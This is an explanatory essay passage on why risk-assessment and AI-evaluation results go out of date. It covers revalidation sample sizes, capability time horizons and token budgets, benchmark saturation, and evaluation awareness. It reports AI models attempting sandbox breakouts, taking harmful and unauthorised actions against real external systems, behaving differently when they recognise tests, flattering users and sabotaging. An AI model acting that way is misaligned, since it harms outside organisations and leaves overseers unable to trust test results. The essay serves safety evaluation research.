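The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a fall of a fifth, *r* is 0.8 and its natural logarithm is −0.223, so the researcher needs (2.80 / 0.223)², or about 157 events. At a rate of 8%, that takes about 2,000 people.

| True fall in the rate | Events needed | People needed if the true rate is 8% |
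|---|---|---|
| 10% | 706 | 8,800 |
| 20% | 157 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 62 | 770 |
| 50% | 16 | 200 |

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of events needed. (The formula assumes that events are fairly rare. When they are common, somewhat fewer are enough.)

In New York City, about 13% of released defendants missed court in 2014, so observing 157 events would require about 1,200 released defendants. Allowing for the people judges kept in jail, the city's courts took on enough cases to reach that number in under four days, so a shortage of cases can't explain why the old tool stayed in use for 16 years.

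If a small county releases 400 people a year and 8% of them miss court, it records 32 events a year and needs almost five years to reach 157. Under California's three-year rule, it would have 96 events by the deadline, enough to detect a fall of about 25% but not one of 20%. It could pool its cases with those of its neighbours, but that might average together places with different rates, like the two districts in New Mexico.

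Even a national system records few events in its smaller groups, so a review can detect only large changes in them. More than 16,000 of the men released in one year reoffended, enough for a review of PATTERN to detect a change of about 2% in men's overall reoffending rate. Only 285 of the women were arrested for violence, enough to detect a fall of about 15% in their rate of such arrests. The smallest detectable fall rises to about 26% for Black women, with 87 arrested for violence, and about 41% for Native American women, with 28. Only one of the 96 Asian women was arrested for violence, so the review could detect almost nothing for that group.

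A revalidation that finds "no significant change" therefore has to state the smallest change its sample could have detected. In the small county, norms that overstated the risk by a quarter could easily pass revalidation.

### Every revalidation describes the past

Researchers can't get outcomes sooner by studying more cases. As with the Chicago models, they have to wait until the follow-up period ends, and then they need more time to gather and analyse the records.

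PATTERN's latest review shows how the delays add up. The last people in its sample left prison in September 2019, and their three-year follow-up ended in September 2022. The report appeared in August 2024, almost two years later. By then the typical person in the sample had been out of prison for more than five years. Everyone in the sample had left before prisons began using PATTERN, so the review's consultants had to calculate their scores from old records.

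The age of the evidence just before the next review is roughly:

age of evidence = follow-up + time to publish + interval between reviews

For PATTERN, the age is 3 + 1.9 + 1 years, or about six, even if every report arrives on time. A three-year review interval like California's would raise it to about eight. More frequent reviews lower the age, but not below three years when the outcome itself takes three years to measure.

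New York's researchers had to discard their newest data, 131,708 cases from 2015, because they could track those cases for only six months after the end of that year, compared with 18 months for earlier cases. Including them would have made missed hearings look rarer than they were. The tool was therefore built without evidence from the five years before its launch in November 2019. The state's bail reform took effect seven weeks after the launch.

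First-year results can give an earlier warning, as with the three-month charges in Cook County. Among the men in PATTERN's latest review who reoffended within three years, 61% did so in the first year and 85% within two, so a researcher who compared first-year rates across release years could spot a large change two years sooner. This works less well for violence, because only 41% of the men arrested for it within three years were arrested in the first. The comparison could also mislead if police took longer to make arrests.

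The next review of PATTERN will be hard to interpret, even if it comes quickly. It will cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. Some of them will be the first to have had a PATTERN score while in prison, and may have been released earlier because of it. Hester and Labrecque warn that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may also have changed whom the police arrested. If the reoffending rate has fallen, the cause could be a lower-risk group of people, fewer arrests or the use of the tool itself, and the AUC and calibration slope can't distinguish between these causes.

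## How dangerous-capability results go out of date

A defendant grows older and may pick up new charges, so his risk assessment goes out of date. A released AI model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same until the developer replaces them, so it is less obvious why a model that couldn't break into a company's network in March would need testing again in September.

A dangerous-capability result from March can be out of date by September. The result depends partly on the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used, and somebody may since have found a setup that gets more out of the same model. A developer may also use the result as evidence that a newer, untested model is safe. The test itself may turn out to be faulty or too easy, or the world may change so that the same skill can do more harm.

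### Measuring AI in human working time

Evaluators often report what a model can do as a time horizon, a measure that the independent evaluator METR introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve to the results:

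log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but varies widely from one task to another. When GPT-5's horizon stood at 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore reliably complete one two-hour step of an attack but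 consistently fail at another step of the same length.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can be a larger or smaller step in difficulty, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

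### The same weights with a larger budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters. Tokens cost money, so evaluators limit how many a model can use in each attempt at a task. A model that reaches the limit before finishing fails the attempt, even if it was close to the answer.

Lyptus Research, a safety firm, applied METR's method to cyberattacks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same study, adds that the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers re-ran the model's failures with 10 million tokens. The weights were the same both times. Since 2024, new models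 had been doubling the horizon every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. (This flatters the budget a little, because the model got a second chance at its failures but couldn't lose its successes.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a similar effect. The Decoder reports that the cyber horizon in AISI's tests rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI points out that long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on them first. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million and reported that models couldn't complete the attack would have been wrong, because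 the budget was too small.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off.

Larger inference budgets raise scores less on other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual, replaced old parts of the transcript with summaries to save space, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the larger one.

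| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
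| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench looks more like a real limit, since using about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how high they would go with more.

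In half of the runs behind the table, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Which figure is more relevant to a threat depends on how soon an attacker would learn whether a step worked. Someone breaking into a network usually learns at once, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days.

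McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods and describe the gains as a lower bound. They did no fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further, for instance on examples of one kind of task). Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this, so a test without it may understate what an attacker could get from the model.

### When a re-test gives a lower score

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, through tools, prompts, budgets and fine-tuning. It can also get worse between tests. In January 2026, METR replaced its agent software, the program that lets a model run commands and see the results, with a system developed by AISI. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, but only the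 two OpenAI models' average scores differed by more than chance would explain.

The lower figure for o3 doesn't mean that the model had become weaker or that the first test was wrong. A model that has done something once under fair conditions can do it, so the higher of two results is usually the better guide to how dangerous the model is. In court, by contrast, a defendant's newest risk score replaces the old one, whether it is higher or lower.

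### Carrying a result over to a new model

The Frontier Model Forum's shortcut lets a developer clear a new model because it scores below an older one already judged safe. The reasoning is sound, because if a stronger model failed a dangerous task under good elicitation, a weaker one will very probably fail it too. But the new model has to be weaker at the skill in question, since a model can be worse at mathematics than its predecessor and better at hacking.

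It is much less safe to infer that a stronger new model lacks a dangerous capability because an old one did. That inference holds only if the update added little to the relevant skill, or if the old model was so far below the dangerous level that the likely improvement wouldn't bring the new one up to it.

A model's name is a poor guide to how much an update added to its capabilities. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of a model named Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The earlier version's results were therefore out of date for the later one, even though both had the same name.

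McFadyen and colleagues also compared models with their successors, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in that analysis. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. This is a problem for anyone applying an older model's results to its successor, since a model usually seems safe because it fails the hardest tasks.

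A small token budget can hide a new model's improvement. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that older models levelled off early, while models released since November 2025 can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. If a developer compares an old model with its successor at a budget where both run out of tokens, the two may look alike, and the old result will wrongly seem to apply to the new model.

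### How fast the frontier moves

The longer a developer relies on an old result, the more new models that result has to cover, and models are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

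Estimates of how fast capabilities improve have also gone out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI says two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

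Forecasts of AI capabilities can also go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes guessing on 14 January that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its error range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

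Some doubt that these figures mean much outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly. METR agrees that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. If Naam is right, old results may go out of date more slowly for harms that involve long, messy projects. The argument is weaker for hacking, where attackers can often check automatically whether a break-in worked.

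A doubling time describes the best models available at each date, so it shows how quickly last year's result stops being a guide to the models that replaced the one tested. It is not evidence that a model released last year has since improved.

### When evaluators revise the test

METR changed its tasks and its agent software at the same time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat the scoring. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

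When METR then re-tested old models, the estimated horizon fell by 35% for one version of GPT-4 and 57% for another, and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for the older models and rose for some of the newest. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks part of this apparent acceleration comes from the change in the test, because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

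GPT-5's figure of 214 minutes is 2.28 times the old figure of 94 minutes for its predecessor, o3. We can use METR's re-tests to work out how much of that increase comes from a difference between the models.

| What changed | Horizon before | Horizon after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software (o3, old tasks) | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Tasks (o3, new software) | 78 minutes | 121 minutes | 1.55 |
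| Model (o3 to GPT-5, new software and tasks) | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.77 |

The three factors multiply to 2.28. The software factor is an elicitation effect, the task factor comes from a revision of the test, and only the factor of 1.77 reflects a difference between models. Comparing the two published figures directly would therefore overstate the improvement by 29%.

The split between the effects of software and tasks depends on which one METR changes first. METR also ran o3 on the new tasks with the old software and got 116 minutes, against 119 with the new software in the same comparison. If METR had changed the tasks first, the new software would have appeared to add about 3% instead of removing 17%. The combined effect, an increase from 94 to 121 minutes, is the same in either order.

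The factor of 1.77 also depends on which tasks METR chose. With the old tasks and software, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138, a factor of 1.47. The individual margins of error are wide, from 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and from 117 to 480 for GPT-5. The comparison is more reliable than those ranges suggest, because METR tested both models on the same tasks, and an unrepresentative selection would tend to push both figures the same way.

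A published result can change even when the model and the tasks don't. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the trend, but it can change whether a model is judged to have crossed a fixed threshold.

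### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used language benchmarks and found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Many benchmarks therefore become saturated within two years, while some last more than five.

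To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divided it by the gap's standard error to get *R*, and calculated:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%. The usual standard error of that gap is 1.7 points. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate, which raises the standard error to 7.8 points. *R*, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 3 / 7.8 = 0.39, and the index is 0.86, which counts as saturated. With the usual standard error, the index would be only 0.05.

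The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on how many questions the researchers used in the calculation. When they used the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. Benchmarks with more questions tended to last longer, as did those written by experts. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

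Tests of dangerous capabilities also become too easy for new models. METR released its expanded task set in late January 2026, and its February progress report described the set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had a harder set. AISI's narrow cyber tasks take a person at most 12 hours, and the newest models succeeded at almost all of the longest ones even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, success rates without the limit would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Results under the limit therefore understate what the newest models can do.

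If a model solved a tenth of the tasks in 2024, that result is still accurate after the test saturates. But for new models that score near the top, the test can only show that they have at least a certain level of skill, not how much more they have. Their scores can be a reason for concern, but they can't show that the models are safe.

Contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, also mainly affects new models. A leak in 2026 can't change what a model trained in 2024 knew, but it can make a newer model look more capable than it is and so exaggerate the difference between the two. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where scores increasingly reflected how much of the code a model had seen in training. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had faulty checks that rejected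 correct solutions, so scores could be too low as well as too high.

### When the world around the model changes

Suppose a model needs 30 million tokens to break into a typical company's network, and this costs more than most criminals would spend. An evaluator might reasonably report that only well-funded attackers could use the model this way. If the price of tokens then falls by 90%, many more people can afford the attack. Re-testing the model wouldn't reveal this, because the score is still correct and only the inference from score to risk is out of date. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, partly because success at low cost shows what attackers with less money could do.

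The danger from a model can also shrink. If companies fix the kind of flaw the model can exploit, the same skill works against fewer systems. If anyone can download a stronger model, an attacker gains little from the old one. Evaluators often measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In the protocol study that CSIS describes, for example, the comparison group had only the internet. Once free AI tools are as common as search engines, that group no longer represents what attackers start with, and the old result overstates what the model adds.

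### How long a wide margin lasts

A result might still last for years if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities and it fell far short of anything dangerous. This is clearly true of some models, such as the first version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's current tasks. If experts judged a horizon of eight hours to be dangerous (a figure invented for this example), GPT-4 would fall short by a factor of 137. AISI's larger budget raised the cyber horizon by a factor of about seven, and two gains of that size would still leave GPT-4 at just under three hours.

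Fithian's finding makes the gap somewhat smaller than it looks, because an AI can easily get from 3.5 to 30 minutes. But 30 minutes is still only a sixteenth of eight hours, and older models gain less from large budgets, so evaluators don't need to re-test GPT-4 for this danger every few months.

At 214 minutes, GPT-5 is short of eight hours by a factor of only 2.2. If it improved by the same factor as GPT-5.3 Codex did when Lyptus re-ran that model's failures with more tokens, it would reach about 12 hours. Frontier models generally have the smallest margins, so the argument is weakest for the models people worry about most.

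Testers' idea of a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities also changes. FrontierMath's first testers gave models 100,000 tokens, later ones gave them 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues gave them 10 million. Each limit probably seemed generous at the time. A margin also means little if the model recognised the test and held back. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR checked for this by having another AI system review the model's reasoning, and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

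A developer can try to make the margin wide enough to cover its next models too. In the same evaluation, METR assessed whether GPT-5 "or near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Considering future models in advance is more careful than assuming afterwards that a successor is similar. METR added that extending the approach would take considerable work as models became rapidly more capable.

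The margin needed depends partly on whether anyone can withdraw the model. In January, METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers no longer offered some of the others to the public. Outsiders can't find new uses for a model after it is withdrawn. But if a developer has published the weights, people can keep trying better software and larger budgets on them indefinitely, and the developer can't take the copies back if a re-test gives a worrying result.

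## How alignment results go out of date

A model that has broken into a test network once remains able to do so for as long as anyone has its weights. A finding that a model doesn't deceive people is less certain, because testers can only sample some situations, count how often the model misbehaves in them, and assume that it behaves much the same elsewhere.

### The choice of situations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of situations matters. Anthropic researchers gave eight of the company's Claude models simulated tasks that no model could complete within the rules. In one set, the model had to find a secret in a hacking exercise, but the only solution lay outside the systems it had permission to attack. In the other, the model had ordinary software and data work that it could finish only by probing or breaking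 out of its isolated environment.

| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Software and data work: runs with an attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of the models is comparable. Mythos 5.1 had the third-worst rate in the hacking exercise and the best in the other tasks. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise but had the worst rate in the other tasks. In a third scenario, modelled on the break-in at Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked the simulated company, so a developer using only that test would have found no difference between them.

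Alignment results can also depend on details as small as where an instruction appears. The researchers replayed parts of a run by Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder not to touch any system outside the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A short test that gives the instruction just before the decision would therefore overstate how well the model obeys it during a day-long job. If customers start giving a model such jobs, results from short tests go out of date even though the weights haven't changed.

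### How often models recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it. The simplest way to measure this awareness is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models. It asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the main purpose of the interaction was to get something done or to measure the model. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

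The AUC for telling tests from real use rose with newer model releases at all three companies compared: from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI.

The direction of this trend is more certain than its size. Anthropic's figures run from a small model, Haiku 4.5, to a large one, Opus 4.6, and larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, so model size may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues found that an unsuitable set of questions can lower the AUC by up to 0.08, more than the whole rise across OpenAI's models, although they reduced this effect by choosing questions separately for each model.

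As with risk scores, a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate rates. In another experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and classified them as tests about half the time. The wording of the questions may have made that answer more likely. Still, a model can evidently distinguish tests from real use fairly well and yet misclassify a lot of real work as tests.

Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write out before answering and count how often it mentions a test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in up to a third of runs, and Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026)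 found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing figures from different tests can't show a trend.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a "test or real" direction. Positions along that direction separated other tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was almost unrelated to whether an answer showed any.

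An AUC of 0.7 is modest, and choosing the best-performing layer of the network inflates it. But the result still shows that if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

### What happens when researchers change the awareness

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also located directions linked to test awareness in the models' internal activity, then pushed the activity along those directions, a technique called steering. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each model carried out in a realistic setting.

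| Model | Unchanged | Awareness increased | Awareness reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 20% | 22% | 42% |
| QwQ | 36% | 56% | 29% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12% | 28% | 9% |

Qwen3 did twice as much harm when it was less aware of being tested, so its ordinary score made it look safer than it was. The other two models did more harm when they were more aware, perhaps because they assumed nobody could get hurt. Steering can also affect a model's behavior in other ways, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the effect of awareness alone.

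The pattern seen in Qwen3 also appeared when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more.

These effects mean that a test score can change while conduct in real use stays the same. If *a* is the share of test situations that a model recognises as tests, then:

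measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 20% of tests (*a* = 20%), the measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If *a* rises to 80%, the measured rate falls by two-thirds, to 2.8%, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. For a model that misbehaves more when it recognises a test, as QwQ did, rising awareness would increase the measured rate instead, so no single correction would work for both models.

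Some evidence suggests that awareness matters less than this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to show a certain coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the difference in how often the habit appeared was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other.

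The model's interpretation of the test's purpose also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than as tests of its boundaries.

Some evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions from tests that models recognise. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a later model's alignment for the same reason. In September 2026 Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, reported low rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo added that, given the model's awareness of being tested, these rates "do not provide substantial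 evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

### When an update changes the model

Developers often retrain a model and keep its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year and explains what went wrong with the April 2025 update.

That update did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

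None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, so the good scores may have been accurate for what they covered. OpenAI thinks several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Good results for the separate changes therefore didn't carry over to the combination.

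Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

Customers can change a model as well, by fine-tuning it for their own work. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. One of them can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A company that turns reasoning off to save money can't rely on a test run with it on. (Kaplan caused this damage deliberately, and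 larger models may respond differently.)

Small changes in scores are hard to tell from chance, as they were in revalidations of risk tools. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Kaplan first compared two samples from an unchanged model to see how much the scores varied by chance. The method could then detect shifts of a few percentage points.

### Training on material that resembles the test

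A developer may respond to a bad result by training the model on similar material. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to some chat questions, and the developer trains it on thousands of similar questions, rewarding it when it refuses. The model might learn to avoid causing harm in general, or it might learn only to refuse questions that look like those. Both would earn full marks on the original test. In the second case a perfect score says little about other situations, so the old link between the score and the risk no longer holds. (This resembles the performative prediction seen in courts.)

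Kaplan describes a case of this found by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in six evaluations, including by sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions, so someone who looked only at the chat scores would have thought the problem was solved.

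Developers can keep some test material out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. These steps are useful, but new questions in a familiar format may still miss misbehaviour outside that format.

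Anthropic will face this problem with its hacking exercise, which it has added to its standard pre-release tests. The company also trains models on impossible tasks in which only giving up earns a reward. The more the training tasks resemble the exercise, the less a good score will show about how a model behaves in other situations.

### A simulation that was real

Anthropic built the exercise after finding four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 took harmful actions against outside systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

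Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems it was acting on were real. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real in its reasoning. The researchers also replayed a moment just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs. It gave up on the plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

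Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, so confusion about what was real doesn't explain every incident. The model assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed its run with a clear note that access was prohibited, it left the target alone.

Anthropic's interpretation of the evidence also went out of date. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded from the same transcripts that the models had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task and had acted recklessly.

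Despite the incidents, the earlier alignment scores may still have been right for the situations tested, but the ranking did not carry over to a new one. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and ahead of most earlier Claude models. In the later hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had the worst rate of the eight models, 82% compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. That exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, a combination Anthropic had never tested before. Nobody knows how many other untested situations would reorder the models again.

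The incidents also weaken a common reason for dismissing bad test results, that the model misbehaved only because it knew the scenario was fake. In the exercise, every run with severe harm included some sign that the model correctly thought the situation was fake. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model also wrote that its situation was fake, but it was actually on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that because its models do much of their training in simulations, they may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

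The four incidents can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because these models had been told to hack and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in other settings. But this kind of harm can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

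An alignment rating can go out of date because of new evidence, even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, described an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

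### Whether broader evidence lasts longer

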